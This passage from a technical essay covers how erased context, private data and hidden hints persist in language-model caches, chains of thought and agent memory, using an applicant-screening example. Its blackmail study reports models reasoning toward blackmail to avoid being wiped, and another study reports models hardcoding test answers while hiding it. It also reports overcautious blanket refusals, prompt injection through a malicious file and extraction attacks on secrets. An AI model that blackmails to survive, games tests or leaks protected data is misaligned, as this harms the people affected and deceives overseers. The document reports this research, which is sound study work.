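In some tests, hiding an outdated fact is almost enough to correct the model's answers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, gave models a zone, the route that followed from it, and a later update to the zone, then asked for the current route. They tested the models with and without a mask that stopped the question and answer from attending to the old zone but left all stored states unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly in 18 of 50 cases without the mask and 46 with it. It answered all 50 correctly when they also masked the old route, or when they recomputed the later states with the old zone hidden.

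Four other models in this test answered all 50 questions correctly without a mask, so masking could not improve their accuracy. In a similar test of smaller models, masking the old zone did not help Llama-3.2-3B, which was right 24% of the time without the mask and 18% with it. Masking the old route raised its accuracy to 50%.

These results are compatible with Li's. In the order-status test, the new value appeared only in the refreshed field, and the model had computed every later state from the old value. In the zone test, the update was part of the later text, so the model processed it normally and could draw a new conclusion from it. Li's appended correction helped for much the same reason.

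Masking was less effective when an answer depended on a chain of facts. In the history given in an example from Zhou and colleagues, Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A made-up update then makes Stanton the creator, so the correct answer to who employs Abe Sapien's creator changes from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar. The researchers hid the outdated records in 600 such cases, and either kept the model's states for the later text or recomputed them with those records hidden.

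| Model | Current answers, states kept | Current answers, states rebuilt | Earlier answers, states kept | Earlier answers, states rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 93.7% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Qwen3-32B still answered 82% of questions about the earlier situation correctly when it could no longer attend to the outdated records. Rebuilding the later states cut this to 45%, so those states had preserved much of the hidden information. The models could get some answers right even after the rebuild because the company's name usually appeared elsewhere in the text. Moving the suffix to close the gap changed accuracy on these questions by at most 1.2 percentage points.

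Removing more of a passage's influence doesn't always improve the answer. In another test, one record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed it to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When the first record was deleted and the rest recomputed, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer in 3 of 60 cases, compared with 36 when the whole first record was masked and all 60 when only the number was masked. Deleting the record had also removed the word "hours", which the later record referred to. The same can happen in a job application if a later paragraph refers back to "the treatment described above".

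### Cancelling the influence with KVEraser

KVEraser leaves the suffix states as they are and tries to cancel the erased span's effect on them. It replaces the keys and values stored for the span with artificial ones that take up the same positions, so nothing needs to move. Later tokens attend to these replacements as well as to the suffix. At a given layer, the replacements should ideally supply the difference between a clean suffix and the existing one:

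$$\sum_{j \in e} \hat{w}_j \hat{v}_j \;\approx\; \sum_{j \in s}\bigl(\tilde{w}_j \tilde{v}_j - w_j v_j\bigr).$$

Here $w_j$ and $v_j$ are the attention weights and values in the original cache, those with a tilde are what exact erasure would give, and those with a hat belong to the replacements. The equation is only a guide because the attention weights must sum to one, so changing some changes the rest. Li and colleagues therefore trained the method on the model's answers instead.

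A small add-on to the model generates the replacements from the prefix and the erased span. Its trainable part is about 0.6% of the model's size. The add-on doesn't use the question, so the system can reuse one edit for many later questions.

For each training example, the researchers removed the span from the text, asked the model a question $u$, and recorded its answer $a_1, \dots, a_N$. They then trained the add-on to minimise

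$$-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P\bigl(a_t \mid \widehat{KV},\, u,\, a_{<t}\bigr),$$

where $\widehat{KV}$ is the cache with the replacements and $a_{<t}$ is the answer up to that token. This loss is high when the edited cache makes the clean answer unlikely. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training began with 80,000 examples in which the researchers inserted an unrelated passage into a Wikipedia article, erased it, and asked for the text next to a marker. They followed this with about 11,500 examples from three tasks, including one in which a malicious file tells an agent to pick the wrong tool.

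One test put two "magic numbers" with the same label in a long context and erased the first, so the answer should contain only the second. KVEraser and exact erasure were both almost always right with contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. From the shortest context to the longest, KVEraser's running time rose by 30%, while exact erasure's rose 17.6-fold.

The method did less well on tasks closer to real use. When the erased span was a misleading passage in a long document, or a malicious file like the one in training, KVEraser was more accurate than the other shortcuts, including telling the model to ignore the span. Exact erasure was even more accurate, but it took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the documents and 10.7 times as long on the task with the malicious file. KVEraser also has to be given the location of the unwanted span, so the company would still need a way to find the hidden line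 in the application. Li and colleagues tested it on only one span at a time.

### Repairing part of the suffix

Another shortcut is to recompute a small part of the suffix. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what share to recompute. Their method deletes the span, corrects the positions, and divides the suffix into regions such as sentences and paragraphs. It ranks the regions by how closely their words match the next question, then recomputes the highest-ranked ones until it reaches the chosen share. For a 20,000-token suffix, a 2% share is 400 tokens.

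On the magic-number task, recomputing 2% of the suffix gave exactly the right answer in 90 to 100% of cases across five models. With the same relevance scores and the same number of tokens, recomputing the highest-scoring individual tokens instead of whole regions lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points in two models. On questions that required several facts from a document, recomputing 5% of the suffix brought accuracy close to that of recomputing all of it.

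The alias experiments also show why recomputing whole regions works better. When Mao and colleagues recomputed the 32 tokens right after the edit, they restored 94 to 101% of the shift toward the new answer. The table came immediately after the alias in this version, so the recomputed tokens covered the whole path from alias to table, and each could attend to updated tokens before it. When they moved the table 250 tokens further on, recomputing the 32 tokens after the edit restored only 1 to 9%.

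Even a repair aimed directly at the table restored only 43 to 74% of the shift in the Llama and Mistral models, compared with about 90% in Qwen3-8B. These repairs work best when a question depends on a few passages. A hiring decision draws on most of an application, so a repair budget of 2 or 5% could miss many of the states that matter.

The regions that Yu and colleagues recompute also depend on the next question, so a different question may need a different repair. The remaining 95 to 98% of the suffix keeps the states that the model computed when the deleted span was still in context, and the recomputed tokens can attend to those states.

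### Likely answers and secrets

A shortcut may be good enough for a passage that is merely irrelevant or out of date. If the portfolio contains an old price list, the company can erase the list, ask some typical questions, and check that the answers match those from a clean context. For the applicant's name, it should also compare probabilities, because the answers can match even when the chance of an interview has changed.

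Keeping the medical note secret is harder, because someone might try to extract it. KVEraser is designed to match the clean model on likely responses to a given request, and someone trying to extract the note may well ask questions unlike any in training. KVEraser also computes its replacement states from the erased span. If two applications differ only in the illness they mention, their replacement states and suffix states will generally differ too. The method does not rule out questions whose answers would reveal that difference. After exact erasure, the two caches are identical because they depend only on the remaining text.

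*MEMENTO* (2026) provides direct evidence that later states can reveal hidden text. It describes a method that trains models to reason in blocks, summarise each block, and then hide the block from later tokens. The researchers put a random five-digit passcode in one block. They trained a small network to read the digits from the states of a later summary, written after the block was hidden, when the model could no longer attend to it. The network got 26.7% of the digits right for Qwen3-8B and 23.0% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 10% by chance. Its accuracy fell to chance when it used a summary from before the passcode.

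If the five guesses were independent, 26.7% accuracy per digit would recover the full passcode about once in 740 tries, compared with once in 100,000 for random guessing. A leak this weak could matter more for the medical note, since whether someone has epilepsy is a single yes-or-no fact. But the attack requires access to the cache and thousands of examples with known passcodes, so someone who can only ask the assistant questions would have a harder time.

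The leftover information can also help the model answer correctly. When the MEMENTO researchers recomputed the summaries' states without the hidden blocks, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, although the text of the summaries was the same. A developer who cares mainly about performance therefore has a reason to keep the original states, while someone protecting a secret would want to delete them.

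*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method that provably recovers a model's exact input from its hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes keys and values. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, under conditions that hold for GPT-2, no two inputs produce the same full set of hidden states, so the difficulty is finding the right input efficiently. The company therefore can't assume that the suffix states are safe to share just because the note's own entries are gone. These results don't prove that anyone could recover an erased note from a real cache, because a cache stores rounded numbers and an attacker who has only the suffix states has less information.

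For a confidential note, the company should therefore recompute the whole suffix. It should also delete the old cache and any copies on other servers, because they still hold the note's keys and values.

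## Reasoning that carries the influence of removed material

Exact erasure doesn't change the wording of the text that remains. If the hiring assistant has already written that the applicant "may need time off", erasing the medical note leaves that remark in its chain of thought.

Let $C$ be the application, $s$ the medical note in it, and $r$ the reasoning the assistant writes after reading both. If the company erases the note but keeps the reasoning, the probability of answer $a$ is

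$$\sum_r P(r \mid C)\,P(a \mid C \setminus s,\, r).$$

If the assistant had never read the note, the first factor would be $P(r \mid C \setminus s)$. Suppose the assistant remarks on time off in 60% of its chains of thought when it has read the note and in 10% when it hasn't. Suppose it then offers an interview 40% of the time after making the remark and 70% of the time otherwise. The chance of an interview is 52% if the company erases the note after the assistant has reasoned about it, but 67% if the assistant never read it. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the reasoning that the company kept.

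### Moving hinted reasoning to a clean prompt

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning can carry influence in this way. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answer multiple-choice questions, each 100 times with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

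They then cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, after its second, and so on to the end. They placed each partial chain after the same question without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer.

The later the cut, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The share of hinted answers usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The model also didn't immediately backtrack from the biased reasoning, although nothing in the question now favoured the hinted answer.

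Macar and colleagues conclude that a hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. Across all their chains of thought, the word "Wait", which often comes just before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. These nudges can add up. If 20 sentences each raise the chance of the hinted answer by 3 percentage points, together they take it from 20% to 80%, even though no single sentence looks like a lie and deleting any one changes little.

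Part of the rise probably comes from how the researchers chose the chains. Let $h_i$ be the chance that the model, without the hint, gives the hinted answer after the first $i$ sentences. If the model writes the next sentence without the hint, the average of $h_{i+1}$ over everything it might write is exactly $h_i$, so the chance doesn't rise or fall on average. But in chains selected because they end in a particular answer, the chance of that answer will tend to rise even if no hint was involved. The gap of at least 10 points between answers with and without the hint is better evidence that the hint mattered. The transplant also shows that the reasoning alone can reproduce the hinted answer once the hint is gone.

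The model might also settle on the hinted answer early and then make up an argument for it. Macar and colleagues think biased but genuine reasoning is a better description, partly because hints like these leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. The transplant can't distinguish these two explanations, since a made-up argument would also become more persuasive as the model read more of it. The distinction doesn't matter for erasure, because the argument persuades the model either way.

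### Names that affect the reasoning about an applicant

Macar and colleagues also studied how Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, screened applicants for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which its decisions varied, and changed only the name and email address. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought, grouped the sentences by meaning, and resampled from each sentence to estimate how much that sentence changed the chance of a yes decision.

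On one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points, while a remark that a director is usually a higher-level position lowered it by 1.8 points. The model wrote the reminder more often when the name suggested a Black woman, and the remark about directors more often when the name suggested a White man. Across the résumés, sentences that helped the candidate tended to be more common for Black women, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

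In a separate regression, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these two groups. This estimate is correlational, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. If the estimate is roughly right, deleting the name after the assistant has reasoned would still leave most of the gap.

Deleting the assistant's conclusion wouldn't help much either. After writing "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence barely changed the chance of rejection because the earlier reasoning had already made rejection almost certain.

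### Deleting a step the model writes again

A developer could delete a suspicious sentence from the reasoning and let the model continue. This often fails because the rest of the context still leads the model to the same idea, which it restates in other words.

Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of times they have to remove its content before it stops reappearing. They cut the chain of thought at the sentence, let the model continue, and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough in meaning, they cut there and resample again.

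A rewritten sentence can also hide how much the original mattered. A simple test replaces sentence $S_i$ with one of different meaning and compares the outcomes, but if the idea returns three sentences later, the test misses most of its effect. The researchers' stricter measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\bigr].$$

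Here $A$ is the outcome when the original sentence is kept, $A'$ is the outcome of a new continuation, $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of that continuation, and $\not\approx$ means two sentences differ in meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if removing the idea does not change the distribution of outcomes.

The researchers applied both measures to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, they started from 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. Under the simple test, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. Under the stricter measure, sentences that laid out a plan stood out as more important, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003). The statements about survival were also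 the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds. Deleting them would therefore remove some of the most alarming sentences but probably not prevent the blackmail.

The stricter measure has two weaknesses. Continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways that could also change the outcome. The measure also relies on software to check whether two sentences mean the same thing, so it can miss an idea that returns in very different words.

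### Handwritten and resampled edits

Replacing a step instead of deleting it requires a source for the new text. The edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written that text at that point, and off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write it, as with a handwritten sentence or one copied from another model. To make on-policy edits, Macar and colleagues sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose ones that expressed what they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

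They compared the text just before and after each edit to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

| Task | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, resampled | Changed plan, handwritten | Changed plan, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

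In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. The difference in final behaviour was larger. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the models blackmailed or exposed anyone, while some resampled ones stopped that behaviour entirely. A tester who inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the reasoning has no influence. In mathematics the models ignored resampled sentences more often, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on the surrounding text.

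Resampling a sentence may not remove an influence, because the model generates the replacement from all the preceding context. If the medical note is still in that context, it can influence the new sentence too.

Models are poor at noticing these edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the chains of thought they gave four open models. Without a warning, the models detected the edits no better than chance. When the prompt warned them that someone might have changed their reasoning, they usually did only modestly better, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own.

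In a harder test, Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had changed one step and asked them to find it. The models almost never found a deleted or paraphrased step, but they found an inserted, irrelevant step in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers could not test the leading commercial models because their interfaces don't let outsiders supply the reasoning.

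These results are compatible with the finding that models often ignore handwritten sentences, because a model can carry on with its original plan without being able to report that anyone interfered with it.

### Private details in the reasoning

When a chain of thought contains a secret, both the model and anyone who can read the reasoning have access to it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had models act as personal assistants with access to a user's profile. In each of 4,160 cases, someone asked for one detail, such as the user's age, during a task such as booking a restaurant. The researchers prompted the models to share only what the task required and to write placeholders instead of private values in their reasoning.

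The eight reasoning models still used private values in 19 to 78% of their chains of thought. Most used a placeholder less than 1% of the time, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so 5% of the time. In about three quarters of the sampled leaks that the researchers read, the model simply recalled the value that someone had asked for.

These values can reach the answer in several ways. In 5.6% of outputs on average, the model carried on reasoning in the answer itself. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age, then started reasoning again and stated it. An attacker can also ask the model to repeat its reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the prompt had not.

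To test whether private values in the reasoning affected the answers, Green and colleagues replaced those values with placeholders before the model answered. The share of cases with an improper disclosure in the answer fell by 3.1 percentage points on average, but the models also omitted 8.1 points more of the details they should have shared. The placeholders made no difference to privacy for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

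A second experiment suggests why. The researchers changed "Female" to "Woman" in the reasoning but not in the prompt, made similar swaps with phone numbers, and checked which version appeared in the answer. Most models used the prompt's version more often, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were the least affected by their reasoning. Removing a value from the reasoning therefore does little to keep it out of such models' answers while it is still in the prompt. It can matter much more once the prompt's copy is gone, because the reasoning may then be the only place where the model can find the value.

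Hiding the full reasoning from users may not be enough to protect a secret. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a prompt told models to reveal some information only to users who gave a password. When users asked directly without the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash never revealed the password or the information in its answers. But the summaries of its reasoning, which its interface also returns, often contained the password. In one example, a user who had forgotten the password asked for a campfire story. The answer refused to tell the story, but the summary included the password.

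Newer models have the same problem. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models three invented personal records and a rule that the logged-in user could receive only their own data. Depending on the model, 3 to 49% of replies revealed protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce this rate for any model.

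The reasoning can also reveal a secret through the decision it leads to. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused in 75% of cases where the person had one and 25% of cases where they didn't. In its reasoning, the model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. If half the people in the records have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that this person has one from 50% to 75%.

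Otroshi Shahreza also tested whether models would repeat data from a removed record when their earlier reasoning still contained it. After the first reply, the next prompt included only the logged-in user's record, so the other person's data remained only in that reasoning. The user then asked what the model had found. Among conversations where the first answer had withheld data that the reasoning contained, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the missing record in 8 of 57, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22 and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The four other models never did.

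The low rates are reassuring about how these models answer one polite question, but they don't show that the data no longer influenced the models, because a model that refuses to repeat a diagnosis can still use it to make a decision.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Some designs control what information can pass between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) changed how models learn from reinforcement learning to try to stop them from using a hint in the prompt without showing it in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

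The models wrote their reasoning and answers normally. When the system reprocessed this text to work out how to adjust the weights, a mask stopped the answer from attending to the prompt. If $z_{ij}$ is the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, the mask sets

$$z_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for every answer token } i \text{ and prompt token } j,$$

which makes the attention weight zero. This encourages the model to take its answer from the reasoning. If the answer depended on the prompt only through the reasoning, it could reveal no more about the prompt than the reasoning does.

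In one test, a small model learned to solve arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Standard training taught the model to follow the hint but rarely mention it, while training with the mask made it mention the hint much more often. In another test, models were rewarded only for writing code that passed tests they could see, so they learned to cheat by storing the expected answers in a table. With standard training, their reasoning almost never revealed this. Models trained with the mask still cheated, but their reasoning revealed it far more often.

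The mask took too much computation for a larger model trained on mathematics, so Jia and colleagues used a variant that lets only the reasoning contribute directly to the changes in the weights. The training problems had no hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as a model with standard training did, so the variant did not reduce their influence. The variant did make the influence easier to see, because the model's reasoning continued to reflect the hints, while the other model's reasoning did so less and less as training went on.

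A hint can still reach the answer through the reasoning, which attends to the whole prompt even when the mask is on. The words of the reasoning can carry the hint, and so can the states stored for those words, which can hold information the words don't express. The mask also applies only during training. Afterward, the model's answers can attend to the prompt again, so the model may have learned to rely on its reasoning but doesn't have to. For the hiring company, this kind of training could make the influence of an applicant's name easier to detect, but it would not remove it.

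### Hiding exploratory blocks

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, trained models to alternate between a "try" block of scratch work and an "outcome" block that states its conclusion. Once the model has written an outcome, the system removes the scratch work that led to it. In training, a mask has the same effect. If a block runs from position $c_s$ up to position $c_e$ and its outcome ends at $o_e$, a token at position $q$ cannot attend to position $k$ when

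$$q \ge o_e \quad \text{and} \quad c_s \le k < c_e.$$

Hiding the scratch work was meant to save memory. In the training data, a block of scratch work averaged 689 tokens and its outcome averaged 103, so hiding the block saved about 85% of the context. It also lowered the model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 73.6 to 67.2. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that some outcomes left out information the model needed later.

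The outcome still contains whatever the model concluded from the scratch work. Suppose the assistant discusses the applicant's epilepsy in a block and ends with the outcome "may struggle with the travel". Hiding the block removes the diagnosis but keeps the judgement based on it. As with the hidden blocks in *MEMENTO*, the outcome's stored states can also keep traces of the scratch work. Recomputing the states would remove those traces, but not the judgement in the outcome's words.

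### Editing one step and continuing

*Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) describes a program that monitors a model's reasoning as it is generated and corrects steps that break a rule. The program can replace an earlier passage, go back a little and try other continuations, or insert a required statement. After each edit, it rebuilds the cache from the first changed token before the model continues.

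One test of editing a model's reasoning steps used cases of hearing loss, where a sudden loss of one kind needs urgent treatment. The model followed the medical protocol in 25.1% of these cases with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and in 83.5% with the edits. For a contrasting condition, the figure rose from 58.9% to 77.9%. Changing a few steps can change the final answer, at least when experts can write down in advance which steps are wrong.

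How much of the old influence remains depends on the kind of edit. If the reasoning so far is $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and the program replaces the passage from $i$ to $j$ with new text $c$, the result is

$$x_1, \dots, x_{i-1},\; c,\; x_{j+1}, \dots, x_t.$$

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia point out that the model then continues exactly as if it had written the edited text itself. But it wrote everything from $x_{j+1}$ to $x_t$ after reading the old passage. Suppose the assistant writes that the applicant has epilepsy, that the job involves driving, and that the applicant is therefore unsuitable. Replacing the first statement with "the applicant took ten months of documented leave" leaves the conclusion in place without a reason for it.

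Rewinding and trying other continuations avoids this problem, because the program discards the old text from that point on. However, the model still reads the prompt before writing each new continuation. If the prompt still contains the medical note, the assistant may well mention the illness again, and the program has to catch each mention.

An inserted statement can reveal an illness, just as a special replacement phrase can. If a rule adds a reminder about equal treatment whenever the reasoning mentions an illness, the company should add the same reminder for every applicant. To also remove the note's influence on the reasoning, the company has to erase the note, discard everything the assistant wrote after reading it, and let the assistant reason again from there.

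## Summaries and stored memory: what survives deletion and what gets lost

An assistant that screens applications for months can't keep them all in its context window. The software around the model regularly deletes old text, usually to save space, and many agents also write summaries and notes that they read in later conversations. A medical note can survive in a summary after the company has deleted the application. The manager's rule against using medical notes can also be lost if a summary that omits it replaces the original conversation.

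### How agents trim their context

In late 2025, Anthropic documented two kinds of context clearing for developers building agents on its models. Once a prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the first kind replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder and keeps the three most recent. The tool calls stay unless the developer chooses otherwise, so the model can still see which files it opened. The second kind deletes the model's older reasoning and by default keeps only the reasoning from the latest turn.

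As in exact erasure, the system then recomputes the later text, but the model's replies stay in the context, including any remark about the applicant's health. The clearing happens on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's program still holds the full history. Agents with a memory tool also get a warning before the clearing starts, so that the model can save what it needs to a file. This is useful in a long software project, but the model could also copy the medical note into that file before the original is cleared.

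Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. When the context nears its limit, typically at 90 to 95% of the window, the program prompts the model to summarise its work, then starts a new context from that summary. Like a rewritten prompt, the summary can carry the influence of anything the model read before writing it.

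### Secrets that survive in summaries

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted secret codes in 500 chat histories to test what an agent's memory would reveal. The codes were random, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, so a model could repeat one only if the memory had supplied it. The memory stored either the user's raw messages, a list of key facts, or one sentence per session. The researchers then asked the agent for the code, asked what it remembered about the user, or sent it a fake debugging command.

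When the agents stored raw messages, Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the codes and GPT-4o-mini revealed 70%. When they stored key facts instead, these figures fell to 29% and 28%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell by only five percentage points. With one-sentence summaries, GPT-4o-mini revealed 2% of the codes and Gemma revealed 27%. Summarising therefore removed many of the codes before anyone asked to delete them.

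The researchers next deleted the codes and tried to extract them again, using 50 of the histories. Their Forgetting Residue Score for a layer of memory $t$, either raw messages or summaries, is

$$\mathrm{FRS}_t = \frac{\text{planted codes still recoverable from layer } t}{\text{all planted codes}},$$

and the headline score is the higher of the two. Deleting only the raw messages brought their score to zero but did nothing to the summaries. Gemma's key-fact summaries gave away 21% of the codes before the deletion and 21% after it. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages, emptying them of the code, or replacing the code with a redaction mark all brought the score to zero.

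The figure of about one in five probably understates the problem for the medical note. A meaningless code is of little use in a summary, but a summariser may well keep the fact that an applicant was ill for ten months. The test also looked for the exact code, so it could not detect a paraphrase, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had read a secret, and whose original record of it was then deleted, with an otherwise identical agent that had never read it. This comparison applies the standard of exact erasure to an agent's whole memory. When asked once, the Qwen2.5-7B agent that had read the secret revealed it in about two thirds of cases, and the other agent never did. The test made the remaining summary by joining the old messages together, so it always contained the secret. The result therefore shows how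 readily a model reveals a secret left in its memory, but it doesn't measure how often real summaries retain one.

In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues split each secret into three labelled parts and stored them in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. No record contained the whole secret, so searching the memory for it and deleting every match would have left the parts in place. Three models still reconstructed the secret in 62 to 99% of cases. Some replies contained the secret but were counted as failures because the model had put it in the wrong field, so a measured leak rate of zero can result from formatting errors.

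### Asking an agent to forget

Users usually ask for deletion in ordinary language, and the agent has to work out what to remove. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 invented dialogues of up to 3,500 turns. The dialogues contain 135 requests to forget 269 facts, and 1,742 questions test the results. Each dialogue has a copy in which small talk replaces the requests. A system generally gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the copy, because otherwise a system that stored nothing would score perfectly.

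To pass a request, a system must withhold the fact, resist five kinds of trick question, learn a similar new fact, and still answer questions about three unrelated facts. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Failing one question is enough to fail a request, but the separate scores are also poor. These are the results for some of the systems running on GPT-5.6-Luna.

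| System | Remembered the facts in the twin | Forgot them on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Whole conversation in context | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |

In most of these designs, a request to forget can't change what the system has stored. A simple retrieval system stores the request as another message. LightMem updates and merges its memories offline, so it can't act on the request during the conversation. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of dialogue once and never edits the result. A-MEM can't delete either, but it sometimes rewrites related notes when a new message arrives, which can overwrite the unwanted fact.

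LangMem can delete facts, but it deleted too much, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. Its 20% score for unrelated facts also reflects poor recall, because the benchmark gives no credit for facts that a system failed to recall in the twin. LangMem did better on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where it kept 74% of the unrelated facts and forgot 40.6% of the targets.

When the whole conversation stays in context, asking a model to forget a fact only tells it to ignore that fact. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed this instruction for 53.6% of the facts it was asked to forget, but it answered only 46% of the questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of its 81 failures on those questions, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information. It overcorrected, much as models did when told to ignore a person's race and gender.

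The systems handled requests to replace a fact better. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but trick questions usually brought back the old one, so an agent can seem up to date while still storing the outdated fact.

Commercial chatbots have had similar problems. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows ChatGPT repeating a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Microsoft's Copilot referred to a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, because the chat history still contained it. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

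"Forgetting" can mean different things. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, which makes a stored memory less likely to come up, from deletion, which changes what the system stores or can recover. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or removing it.

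### Tracing copies back to their source

A system can delete the copies derived from a text if it records their provenance, meaning which text the model had in its context when it wrote each reply, fact or summary. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing this record with every memory, along with the time, the supporting evidence and how the model transformed it. Without this record, nobody reading the remark "may need time off" can tell that it came from a medical note.

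Ohrimenko defines deletion through these records. To delete a message $m$, the system must also delete every reply the model wrote with $m$ in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those in its context, and so on:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m').$$

In her example, message 1 is "I live in Paris". The model has this message in its context when it writes replies 2, 4 and 8, but not when it writes reply 6. Deleting message 1 therefore deletes replies 2, 4 and 8, whether or not they name the city, and leaves reply 6 and the user's other messages in place.

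Under this rule, deleting one message removes every later reply if the model always sees the previous exchange, because each reply then depends on the one before it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits these deletions by giving the model at most five relevant earlier messages with each question.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, worked out the price. Suppose a memory depends on $f$ messages and users delete each message with probability $p$. The memory survives only if all its sources do, which has probability

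$$(1-p)^f.$$

If users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on a hundred has a 37% chance. In tests, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time. The answers were no worse with the second method. The system can also rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages, which restored the quality of the answers but required one extra model call for each affected session or window.

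Recording only the sources that most resemble each memory would take fewer resources, but it could miss a source, because a summary can include a single detail from a message and leave out the rest.

Deleting a memory from a database may also leave copies in backups or in unused parts of the disk. Ameur and colleagues found that when the popular memory program mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. Their own system encrypts each memory with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying the key for one message makes everything derived from it unreadable, including copies that nobody has found. In their test, an attacker with every file and all the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had an independent key, and none when the keys depended on their sources.

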